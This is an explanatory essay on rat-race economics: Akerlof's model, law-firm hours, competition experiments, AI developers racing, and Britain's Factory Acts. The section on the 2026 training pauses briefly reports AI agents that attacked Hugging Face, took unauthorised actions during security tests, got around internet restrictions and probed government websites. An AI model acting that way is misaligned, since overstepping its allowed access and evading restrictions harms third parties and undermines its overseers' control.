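Anna and Ben's employer rewards long hours for no stated reason. The economist George Akerlof gave one in *The Economics of Caste and of the Rat Race* (1976). The paper starts from the standard model of perfect competition, in which people's lives are about as pleasant as their tastes and abilities allow, so firms should compete for staff by offering the hours and pace that people like. Akerlof showed how firms could end up doing the opposite if they cannot tell one applicant from another.

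His example is a production line whose workers share the proceeds of their total output. Some are inclined to work hard and others are not, but the employer can't tell them apart. Suppose a quick worker produces $200 worth of goods a day and a slow one $120, and the line has equal numbers of each. Everyone then earns the average, $160, which is $40 more than a slow worker produces and $40 less than a quick one does.

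A firm can attract only quick workers by running its line uncomfortably fast. Suppose the discomfort is as bad as losing $20 a day for a quick worker and $90 a day for a slow one, and the extra speed adds nothing to output. A line with only quick workers pays $200 a day, which is worth $180 to a quick worker after the discomfort, more than the $160 paid on a mixed line. The same job is worth only $110 to a slow worker, who can earn $120 on an ordinary line staffed by slow workers. The slow workers therefore stay away, and the quick workers put up with $20 of discomfort a day only to show that they are quick.

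No firm can easily return to a comfortable pace on its own. If it offered $200 a day for ordinary work speed, it would attract slow workers, its average output would fall, and it could no longer afford the wage. The economists Rebitzer and Taylor, who reviewed this research, conclude that firms hiring hard workers may all have to demand an uncomfortable level of effort, even though they would all be more profitable if they agreed to demand less.

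The mix of workers determines who gains from a rule that slows down every line. With equal numbers of each type, everyone would be back on $160. The slow workers would gain $40 and the quick ones would lose $20, so the quick workers would have good reason to oppose the rule. If only one worker in ten were slow, the average would be $192, and the quick workers would gain $12 each as well. A single firm might still be afraid to slow down first, because slow workers would gain $72 from moving there and would be the keenest to apply. Rebitzer and Taylor suggest that overwork can persist in this second case, where slow workers are rare, even though every firm would be better off without it.

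### Long hours at two law firms

Akerlof's production line was deliberately unrealistic. In *Rat Race Redux* (1996), Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor looked for the same pattern in large American law firms, where young lawyers work for a salary as associates and hope to become partners, who own the firm and share its profits.

If 100 partners in a law firm divide the profits equally, a partner who brings in an extra $10,000 keeps only $100 of it, so each partner is tempted to let the others do the work. The partners therefore want to promote associates who will work hard anyway. They cannot observe that trait directly, but they can see how many hours an associate bills over several years. Associates who would prefer shorter hours then work long ones to look like the people the partners want. In the model by Landers and colleagues, the two kinds of lawyer are equally productive and differ only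 in the hours they like to work.

Rebitzer and Taylor surveyed associates at two large firms on the East Coast. Most said they would prefer shorter hours with correspondingly lower pay, but how willing they were to cut back depended on how long other associates worked. They also found that partners treated long hours as a sign of motivation when deciding whom to promote.

The dependence on colleagues' hours is the most informative result, because associates who worked late only for enjoyment or money would have little reason to care when their colleagues went home. This result does not prove that signalling is the cause, since lawyers on the same case may also need to work at the same time. But on either explanation, an associate cannot get the shorter week she wants by acting alone. The evidence is limited because it comes from two firms in one profession, and because people may not do what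 they tell a survey they would do.

Later surveys also suggest that many young lawyers would give up pay for time, though they are weaker evidence of a rat race. In an unscientific ABA Journal survey described in Above the Law's *A Question for Biglaw Associates* (2007), 84.2% of 2,377 respondents said they would accept less pay for a lower billable-hours requirement. Some wanted only a small change, but 27.8% chose a 10% cut in hours and 13.5% chose a 25% cut, and most would have accepted an equal percentage cut in pay. The answers do not show whether the lawyers would still want shorter hours if their colleagues kept the old ones, which is what the rat-race model depends on.

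Bloomberg Law's *Partners, Associates Have Totally Different Views on Long Hours* reports that more than half of the "Gen-Z" associates in a more recent survey would also trade some salary for fewer billable hours. Partners mostly seem satisfied with their pay and hours. This difference fits the model, in which firms promote the people who mind long hours least, but partners also earn far more, which may be why they are content. Bloomberg Law's *Associates Feel Market Swings as Partners’ Paydays Soar* (2026) reports that partners and associates were both more satisfied with their jobs in 2025 than in 2021, but that burnout and the pressure to bill hours remained high, especially among less experienced lawyers.

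*Agglomeration and Hours Worked* (2006) found that young lawyers worked an average of 50.32 hours a week in larger cities and 48.26 in smaller ones. Middle-aged male lawyers worked about the same hours in both, as did people outside the professions. A young lawyer in a big city has more rivals and has yet to establish a reputation, so a rat race would produce this pattern. But big cities may also attract more ambitious young people, who would have worked long hours anywhere. The researchers knew of only one other paper with evidence of rat-race effects, the law-firm study, so for 30 years after Akerlof's article the theory had very little data behind it.

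### Other reasons to work long hours

Some people work long hours because they like the work or want the money more than the free time. Others do it to learn. A junior doctor or consultant gains skills on the job that will raise her pay for decades, and the training may be worth more to her than her current salary. In theory she should be willing to pay for the position, but few people at that stage can afford to, so they may compete for positions by working harder, even if the employer knows exactly how able each of them is. A limit on hours would relieve that pressure, but it could also leave them with less practice.

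In *Working Long Hours and Early Career Outcomes in the High-End Labor Market*, Gicheva (2013) studied people who had taken the business school admission test. Among those working more than 47 hours a week, five extra hours were associated with a 1% increase in annual wage growth. She found no such relationship at shorter hours. The long hours may have impressed employers, taught the workers something or got more done, and pay data alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

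One person's long hours can also be worth more to an employer than the same hours split between two people. The economist Claudia Goldin argues that this happens where one worker cannot easily stand in for another, for instance because clients want to deal with the lawyer who knows their case. If so, hours could fall as firms found ways for colleagues to share work. Miller and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect such a fall if people work late to outrank one another.

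The researchers ran an experiment to isolate the effect of competition. They paid students $25 each to test a tablet program for a professor in an hour-long session. The students had to work for only ten minutes, but the researchers asked them to stay for as long as they could, up to 40 minutes. In some groups of four, the student with the highest output also won a $30 prize. The students did not know about the prize when they accepted the job, so competitive people could not seek out the sessions that offered it. They also could not use long hours to signal anything to a future employer, because the job was a single session.

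In an experiment by Miller and colleagues, 7% of students worked the full 40 minutes when there was no prize, and 30% left within seven seconds of the minimum time. With the prize, 55% worked the full 40 minutes, and total effort rose by more than 80%. But a bonus for each unit of output, regardless of rank, raised effort by about as much, so the fact that people work longer for a reward doesn't prove they are in a rat race.

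A limit on hours has very different effects under the two kinds of bonus. Four equally able students competing for $30 can each expect to win $7.50 on average, whether they all stop after ten minutes or all stay for 40. If they all stay, they work an extra half-hour for no extra money, and a ten-minute limit would prevent that. A student who earns a bonus for each unit of output makes more money by working the extra half-hour, however long the others stay. The same limit would cost her that money without helping her colleagues.

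A similar change reverses the result for Anna and Ben. If the employer also pays each of them £5,000 for the extra ten hours a week, they can expect £11,000 each when both work 50 hours (£10,000 + £5,000 − £4,000). That is £1,000 more than when both work 40, so a 40-hour limit would leave them both worse off.

Extra work that gains the contestants nothing may still benefit someone else. In the experiment, a 30% increase in work time would have paid for the prize, and the employer got a far larger increase than that. The cost of each unit of output fell by over 30%. A limit that all the contestants would welcome may therefore leave their employer or customers worse off. In Akerlof's example, by contrast, a faster line costs the quick workers $20 a day and produces nothing extra for anybody. Anyone arguing for a limit has to show whether the extra work it would prevent benefits others.

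Men worked longer than women when competing for the $30 prize, but not for a $15 prize or under the other payment schemes. All the students had set aside the full hour, so lack of time doesn't explain the difference. In an ordinary career, someone who has to collect children from school may also be unable to match a colleague's hours. The experiment tested students for at most 40 minutes, so it is much better evidence that competition lengthens work than of how people behave over years in a profession.

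### Does a worker's consent settle the matter?

Since 1998, Britain's Working Time Regulations have capped the working week at an average of 48 hours, normally measured over 17 weeks, but most adults can opt out by agreeing in writing to work longer. An employer may not punish a worker for refusing, and a worker who has signed can withdraw by giving notice.

The simple case for the opt-out is that a worker knows her own circumstances better than Parliament does. If she is saving for a house, she may badly want the overtime. Some employers argue along similar lines. Irving, a Los Angeles lawyer quoted in ABA Journal's *Associates in the Trenches*, opposed lowering the billable-hours requirement for all his firm's associates, who started on $145,000 a year and had to bill 2,000 hours. He said most of the firm's recruits wanted top pay and an absorbing job, and that firms should offer a choice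 of hours and pay.

But a signed opt-out shows only that a worker prefers long hours given the hours her colleagues work. Anna would sign one because she would expect to lose the promotion to Ben otherwise, but she would also vote for a 40-hour limit on them both. Counting opt-outs therefore doesn't show how many people want to work long hours. To find that out, someone would have to ask them, as the law-firm study did, what they would choose if their colleagues worked less too.

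The ban on punishing people who refuse is least useful to someone in Anna's position. Her employer can promote Ben because he got more done, without punishing her, and she would struggle to prove that her refusal affected the decision. A choice of tracks, like the one Irving suggested, has a related weakness. If partners read long hours as a sign of motivation, an associate who picks the lighter track will seem less motivated to them, so those who still hope for partnership will avoid it even if they would prefer shorter hours.

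An opt-out does much less harm where the employer pays for each extra hour and the overtime affects nobody else's wages or prospects. This is close to Mill's exception for the few who work on the day of rest and earn more for it. A government could try to limit opt-outs to such cases by allowing them only for paid overtime and forbidding employers to consider hours in promotion decisions. That ban would be hard to enforce, since managers generally know who stays late.

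## Do AI developers put the same pressure on one another?

Two AI companies can be in much the same position as Anna and Ben, the employees competing for one promotion. Each might accept a slower pace, but only if the other does too. The AI workers who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement cited "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, which is what game theorists call a contest like Anna and Ben's.

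### A race between two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies, Alpha and Beta, must each choose whether to train their next model at full speed or slow down. Whoever finishes first will earn $100 billion and the other will earn $20 billion. If they go at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning and can expect $60 billion if there is no accident. A serious accident would wipe out both companies' earnings. Its probability is 5% if both slow down and 25% if either races, because the danger comes from the most advanced model, whoever builds it. The table shows expected earnings in billions of dollars.

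| | Beta slows down | Beta races |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha slows down | Alpha 57, Beta 57 | Alpha 15, Beta 75 |
| Alpha races | Alpha 75, Beta 15 | Alpha 45, Beta 45 |

If Beta slows down, Alpha can earn 75 by racing or 57 by slowing down too. If Beta races, Alpha can earn 45 by racing or 15 by slowing down. Beta faces the same choice, so both race, although each would earn 12 more if both slowed down. A cap on both companies gives each of them 57. A cap on Alpha alone leaves it with 15 and doesn't make anyone safer, because Beta's racing keeps the chance of an accident at 25%.

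This result depends on the winner earning much more than the runner-up. If both companies earned $60 billion whoever finished first, neither would lose money by slowing down.

The pressure to race also depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose racing raised the chance of an accident to 50%. A company that raced alone would expect to earn 50, less than the 57 from a joint slowdown, so neither would want to start a race. But if Beta raced anyway, Alpha would do better by racing too, earning 30 instead of 10. So both might slow down or both might race, depending on what each expected the other to do. A cap would be easier to enforce in this case, since a company that trusted its rival to comply would want to comply too.

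The result changes again if Alpha is so far ahead that it would finish first even after slowing down. It can then expect 95 if it slows down and 75 if it races, so it has reason to slow down even without a law. That reason disappears once Beta gets close enough to overtake it.

The table doesn't include harm to anyone outside the two companies. If an accident would also harm the public, a slowdown could be worth imposing even when neither company would gain from it.

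### More teams, and more knowledge of rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among any number of teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of working and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

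A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 1 − e if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, where s is the safety level that all the teams have chosen. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

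(s × e)/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2 and e = 1, two competing teams choose complete safety, but five choose a safety level of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and his co-authors also give formulas for teams that know more. With the same μ and e, those formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
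|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When every team's skill is public, the most skilled team can be only as careful as its lead over the runner-up allows, and the average lead falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. The exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill affects who wins far more than cutting corners does. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

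Teams in this model choose once and cannot respond to one another, so a team can use what it knows about a rival only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Real companies can change course when they see what a rival is doing, so this knowledge may help them cooperate.

### When can rivals slow down together?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster is possible only when the leading firm's models are ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

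Racing and pacing can both be stable when the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that race, lies in this range:

(1 − g)(α − β) ≤ hazard ≤ (1 − g)α

Below the range, two firms that start level with safety research cannot keep to its pace, because either would gain by racing. Above the range, they can, and a race in which both always go at full speed is no longer stable. In one of the paper's examples, safety research advances at half the top speed, α is 2 and β is 1, so the range runs from 0.5 to 1.

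The example uses a hazard of 0.9, where either outcome is possible. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing, and then has to race again, gets about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start, which is enough to make it race. If the rival will also slow down once it has caught up, the leader does better by slowing down. The firms can sustain this if each threatens to race forever if the other breaks away.

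The threat works only if rivals find out in time that a firm has broken away. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so rivals may not notice until the firm has a large lead. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of danger, firms can keep to a shared pace only if the time between building and releasing a model is short enough. A voluntary cap would therefore need a way to check unreleased models.

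### What does one company's restraint achieve?

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares a race among three laboratories with a rule that sets one pace for all of them. The model covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The laboratories decide how much compute to use for making models more capable. Slower progress gives safety research more time, but a laboratory that slows down is less likely to win the commercial prize.

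Three racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The chance is 53% with two racing laboratories and 81% with four. If three laboratories instead follow the common rule that maximises their joint profits, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. Each racing laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates, and each month of delay reduces its chance of winning the prize. It would therefore accept another month's delay only if the delay removed 33 times as much danger as would justify the same delay under the common rule.

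When a single laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. How rivals respond to a small slowdown depends on the size of the prize relative to a laboratory's value without it. With three laboratories, the other two slow down a little if the prize is more than three times that value and speed up if it is less.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the strength of competition so that racing laboratories would spend half their compute on research, which means the model is not evidence of how strong competition really is. It also leaves out what companies earn from customers along the way.

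Other researchers are more hopeful about restraining only some developers. They start from the race model in *To regulate or not* (2019), where developers either take precautions, which take money and time, or skip them and go faster by a factor of s. In a short race for a large prize, precautions are better for the group if the risk of disaster from skipping them exceeds 1 − 1/s, but developers take them voluntarily only if that risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Regulation to improve safety is useful when the risk is between the two thresholds.

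Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, modelled this race on a network where a few developers have many more rivals than the rest. In the model, developers tend to copy a rival that earns more than they do. When the researchers made the best-connected developers always take precautions, one such developer in a population of 1,000 was usually enough to make everyone else careful in a long race. A short race required more of them, but still a small minority.

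This is the most favourable modelling result for a partial cap, but it may not apply to frontier AI. In the model, others copy the best-connected developers because those developers earn money from many races at once. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, the unequal network behaved much like one in which every developer had the same number of rivals. The few frontier companies nearly all compete with one another, so their market looks more like the equal network. Other developers would also be unlikely to copy a capped company that lost customers. And a disaster in this model harms only the developers that took the risk, whereas in Gan's model it ruins all of them.

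There is also a little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and earned more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied.

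The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect how they played. The data supported neither prediction. In a later exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the odds of a player making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high just after the opponent had made one, other things being equal. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their main predictions failed, another experiment would need to confirm them. Companies with boards, lawyers and months to decide may also behave differently from the participants.

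### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies have made their own safety policies depend on what their rivals do. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under a provision added in October 2024, Anthropic might also lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer had reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level of ability without equivalent measures. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Alpha, in the two-company example, would likewise slow down alone only if it were far ahead.

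In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause much like Anthropic's from 2024 to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous abilities. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

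These clauses are better evidence of competitive pressure than general complaints about it, because each company stated in advance how a rival's actions could change its own conduct. But a company that had simply become less willing to pause might have written the same clause, since a rival's behaviour is a convenient excuse for relaxing a burdensome promise.

Both companies also said in June 2026 that restraint would need more than one company. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause development, and OpenAI said that democratic governments, not "private companies acting alone", must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Companies have an interest in saying this because a rule for everyone would also hold back their competitors.

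### The pauses of 2026

Within months, both companies had nevertheless stopped some of their training without waiting for a law or for each other.

| Announced | Company | What it stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
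| 31 August | Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning for unreleased models, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks | Claude's unauthorised actions during security tests |
| Late September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in further safeguards | Agents that evaded their restrictions |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | A higher standard of safety and security |

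The details of OpenAI's August pause come from the company's own account, *Path to Astra*. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic was the second of the leading laboratories to disclose such a pause. Reports differ on what prompted OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

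Anthropic's six-week delay is the strongest evidence against the idea that no company can slow down alone. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start of pre-training from November to January, and that Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic used the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, and moved more than 100 extra employees to safety projects. KTVU reports that the company had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut on 19 November, 11 days before it announced the delay. That money may have made the delay easier to afford, but the company also had new shareholders who might have objected.

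The other pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because they followed security failures. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm risks lawsuits and government intervention if it carries on, so it may have good commercial reasons to pause. During all the pauses, the companies could still sell the models they had already released.

Competitors kept releasing models. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later, according to the Hindustan Times and 9to5Mac. Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon around 1 October, just after OpenAI halted GPT-6.1 Astra. Argon's replacement, Gemini 4 Neon, was the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. That puts its release in the second half of November, around when Anthropic had originally planned to begin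 pre-training. Google says in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model ranks third on a widely used index of AI ability.

These releases show that rivals did not all stop when one company did. They do not show that rivals sped up to exploit the pauses, since the rivals must have begun training the models before the pauses. They also do not show whether OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop alone, but competition may still have kept them short. Anthropic's six-week pause was shorter than the few months that usually separate the leading American companies, so the company could hope to make up the lost time. All four pauses happened at two companies in the same four months, so researchers cannot separate the effect of competition from the effects of the incidents, the companies' beliefs about danger or their fear of regulation. To do so, they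 would need to compare similar companies with and without close competitors, or see records of pauses that a company considered and rejected.

### The race to the top

Competition can also spread good practices. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it was part of the reason for founding Anthropic. He writes that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. After a few do, those employers usually become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect, and other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

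The best recent example is the promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic made it on 12 September 2026, and Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would match it. Given the timing, one company's promise probably prompted the other's, which is hard to establish for any of the pauses. But neither company has fully kept its promise, and giving evaluators this access does not require a company to train more slowly.

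A company can match many safety measures without losing its place in the race. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, such an agreement does not slow the race. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, but the laboratories would offset some of the extra safety by going faster.

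Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He admits that leading gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects on thezvi that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt better practices. He sees less reason for Anthropic to stay in front, since Amodei concedes that a company can still influence others to some extent without leading.

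## What happened when working-hours laws covered only some people?

No law has yet capped AI training, so nobody knows how developers not covered by a cap would respond to one. Laws on working hours have a long record. Most of them at first covered only some workers or trades, and employers soon found ways to use the workers who weren't covered.

### Textile mills before other trades

The *Factories Act 1833* applied to British mills that used water, steam or other mechanical power to process cotton, wool, flax, silk and similar fibres. With some exceptions, children under nine could not work there, those under 13 could work up to nine hours a day, and anyone else under 18 could work up to twelve. Mill owners had evaded earlier laws, which relied on visitors whom local magistrates were supposed to appoint, so Parliament created four government inspectors.

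The Act set no limit for adults and covered almost no trade outside textiles. Most politicians thought adults should be free to make their own bargains with employers. The socialist Sidney Webb gave another reason in his preface to Hutchins and Harrison's *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), writing that Parliament tackled one proven evil at a time and ignored people who pointed to equally bad conditions elsewhere. Even within textiles, lace mills were exempt, and silk mills could employ children under nine and have those under 13 work ten hours a day. Silk had the largest proportion of children of any textile industry, as Nardinelli notes in *Child Labor and the Factory Acts* (1980), so the looser rules went to the employers who would have lost the most money under the full limits.

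Parliament extended the limits to women in 1844, and in 1847 it cut the working day of women and young people to ten hours. Men still had no limit, but many had campaigned for the change because they could not run the machines without women and children, and so expected to go home at the same time. When some employers tried to stop the ten-hour limit from taking full effect, Leonard Horner, one of the inspectors, asked 10,270 men in the mills for their views, and 70% wanted a ten-hour day even if it reduced their wages. Other workers had signed petitions for repeal but later testified that they had done so under threat of dismissal.

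The men did not get what they expected, because the law limited how long a woman could work but let her employer choose the hours, at any time between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. Employers could keep the machinery and the men going for longer by sending helpers in and out in shifts, known as relays. By 1849, 114 mills in Horner's district used relays, and most of them ran for thirteen and a half hours a day, including meals. At one mill near Manchester, 335 women and young people came and went at different times of day. Some lived two miles away, so an hour off in the afternoon was little use to them. An inspector who found a woman at her machine in the evening could not tell whether she was in her tenth hour or her twelfth.

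Owners who kept to ten hours complained to Horner that they could not compete with those who used relays. Enforcement also differed from place to place. Some magistrates, a number of them mill owners, refused to convict, and the inspector for Scotland would not prosecute as strictly as his colleagues. In 1850 a court ruled that relays were legal.

The Act of 1850 then confined the work of women and young people to a fixed twelve-hour period that began at either six or seven in the morning and included an hour and a half for meals, and it required them to stop at 2 p.m. on Saturdays. This added two hours to the working week, and some campaigners called it a betrayal, but inspectors could now enforce the limit by looking at the clock. The Act did not cover children under 13, so employers could still spread their hours across the longer day. Inspectors soon found 257 mills using 3,742 children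 to assist the men after the women had gone home. A proposal to include children had failed by one vote because opponents suspected that its real purpose was to limit men's hours. Parliament applied the fixed hours to children in 1853.

Many workers wanted a simpler rule that stopped the factory engine at a fixed time. Parliament rejected the idea in 1853 and 1855 because it would have openly limited men's hours. A cap on each AI training run resembles the limit on each woman's hours, since a developer can keep its chips running by starting one run after another. A cap on a developer's total compute for the year is closer to stopping the engine.

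The exemption for men might have encouraged employers to hire them instead of women. Hutchins and Harrison give these percentages for the textile workforce:

| | Children under 13 | Boys aged 13 to 18 | Women and girls over 13 | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1838 | 5.9 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 22.8 |
| 1850 | 6.1 | 11.5 | 55.9 | 26.5 |
| 1856 | 6.6 | 10.6 | 57.0 | 25.8 |

Women's share rose slightly throughout, so men did not replace them in large numbers. Men may have replaced teenage boys, whose share fell by 4.6 percentage points between 1838 and 1850 while men's rose by 3.7. But machinery was also changing in those years, so the table cannot show how much the law contributed to these changes.

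### Potteries, workshops and homes

Children in the potteries had no such protection. Boys as young as six carried plates into drying rooms that could reach 148°F (64°C). In the early 1860s a group of pottery owners, including Minton and Wedgwood, asked the Home Secretary for a law against the early employment of children. They wrote in their petition, printed in 1863, that they could not solve the problem by voluntary agreement because only some employers would consent. An AI company that wants to slow down but expects a rival to refuse is in the same position.

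Parliament brought pottery and five other trades under the Factory Acts in 1864. Three years later, one manufacturer wrote that nineteen-twentieths of earthenware makers, himself included, had opposed the law at first, and that the same share would now be unwilling to lose it. His fractions are only a guess. If they are roughly right, the famous firms had asked for a rule that most of their competitors did not want, perhaps partly because it would cost those competitors more. But those competitors probably would not have wanted to keep the law if it was hurting them.

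Each extension of the law created a new boundary between the people it covered and those it didn't. The 1864 Act covered cutters of fustian, a thick cotton cloth, if they worked for hire. A man who employed only his own family could still work all night, while a neighbour who hired one or two women had to stop at six. The two were competing for the same work, and the cutters complained.

Birmingham's metal trades had the same difficulty on a larger scale, because large factories and tiny workshops made the same goods. About 2,000 children under ten worked in the town, and the workshops employed children at younger ages and for longer hours than the factories did. A government commission warned that a law covering only factories would reward the workshops for having the worst conditions. The warning was a prediction, not a count of jobs that had already moved to workshops.

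There is some evidence that children left the covered mills. Özgür (2012), in *Senior vs. Polanyi on the Motivations Behind the 1833 Factory Act*, quotes the Victorian writer William Cooke Taylor, who reported that the number of factory workers aged nine to thirteen in Manchester fell from 21,977 in 1835 to 10,627 in 1839. Taylor said they had gone into mines and other unhealthy work, or become vagrants. But he defended the factory system, and these totals do not show where any child went. The law also relied on certificates of age, so some of the missing children may have stayed in the mills, passing as 13-year-olds.

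Businesses exempt from limits on working hours did not always have the advantage. Of about 120,000 people in the English hosiery trade in the early 1860s, only 4,063 came under the Factory Acts. Many of the others worked at home or in small shops, where some children started at the age of four or five and worked past midnight. But factories with steam-powered frames made stockings far more cheaply, despite the limits on their hours. Long hours at a hand frame could not make up for worse equipment, except on the finest goods, which still needed hand work.

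In 1867 Parliament extended regulation to most remaining manufacturing but treated small employers more leniently. It put certain industries, and any other workplace with at least 50 people, under the Factory Acts. A separate law for smaller workshops limited women to ten and a half hours of work but let employers spread those hours between five in the morning and nine at night. The same weakness in earlier law had made relays possible. Parliament also left inspection of the workshops to local authorities, which mostly didn't do it, so the factory inspectors took over in 1871. Coverage had widened greatly since 1833, but this had taken a generation.

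### Did large mills want the law?

Marvel (1977), in *Factory Regulation*, argued that leading manufacturers supported the 1833 Factory Act because it would hurt their competitors, although historians have usually credited the Factory Acts to reformers who wanted to protect children. The large mills mostly ran on steam. Owners of smaller mills on rivers relied more on children and wanted them to work long hours to make up for time lost to droughts and floods (Jane Takes On History, *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor*, 2020). A limit on children's hours would therefore cost the small mills more. If it also reduced the supply of cloth, the price would rise, and the mills with the smallest new costs would profit.

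Nardinelli's figures make it plausible that the Act favoured steam-powered mills over water-powered ones, even though it covered both. In 1835, before the inspectors began to enforce the Act, the proportion of children was 50% to 200% higher in water mills than in steam mills. At the bottom of that range, he estimates that children made up 21% of workers in water mills and 14% in steam mills. If each kind of mill had 100 workers and the law added three shillings a week to the cost of each child's work, the water mill would pay 63 shillings more a week and the steam mill 42. If higher prices then brought each mill another 50 shillings a week, the steam mill would gain 8 shillings and the water mill would lose 13.

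That doesn't prove that anyone passed the law to ruin water mills. Parliament let them add three hours a week to make up for lost time, which suggests that ruining them wasn't the aim. Their later decline is weak evidence too, since *The Industrial Revolution*, a general history, describes small water mills as already dying out in 1833.

Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, attribute mill owners' disagreement about regulation to differences in their machinery and costs. They find that business leaders in the reform movement used figures from their own accounts to answer claims that shorter hours would destroy profits. An owner who could afford shorter hours may have supported the law out of self-interest, but he may also have found it easier to follow his conscience.

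Other groups also had something to gain. The economist Nassau Senior wrote in 1837 that adult cotton spinners had exaggerated the suffering of children to shorten their own day and raise their pay. Karl Polanyi, a twentieth-century social theorist, thought landowners had used the factory laws against mill owners, who wanted cheaper food. All these motives could have operated together, because a bill needs votes from people who want it for different reasons.

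The effect of the Acts is also uncertain. According to Özgür, Nardinelli concluded that higher family incomes and better machinery were already reducing child labour and that the law only hastened the decline. *Child labour and industrialization* (You, 2025) shows that historians still disagree about when child labour fell and how much legislation contributed.

### An eight-hour day for every trade, or for those that choose it

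By 1890 British law limited the hours of women and children in factories, but most men depended on whatever limits their unions could win. Campaigners for an eight-hour day wanted a law that included men, but they disagreed about whether Parliament should impose it on every trade at once or let each trade decide. Sidney Webb and Harold Cox discussed both options in *The Eight Hours Day* (1891).

Letting each trade vote on its own hours had clear attractions. Farm workers at harvest time and men tending a furnace had different reasons to work long days, and they knew more about their own work than Parliament did. A vote would also solve Mill's problem of who goes home first, because the result would bind everyone in the trade.

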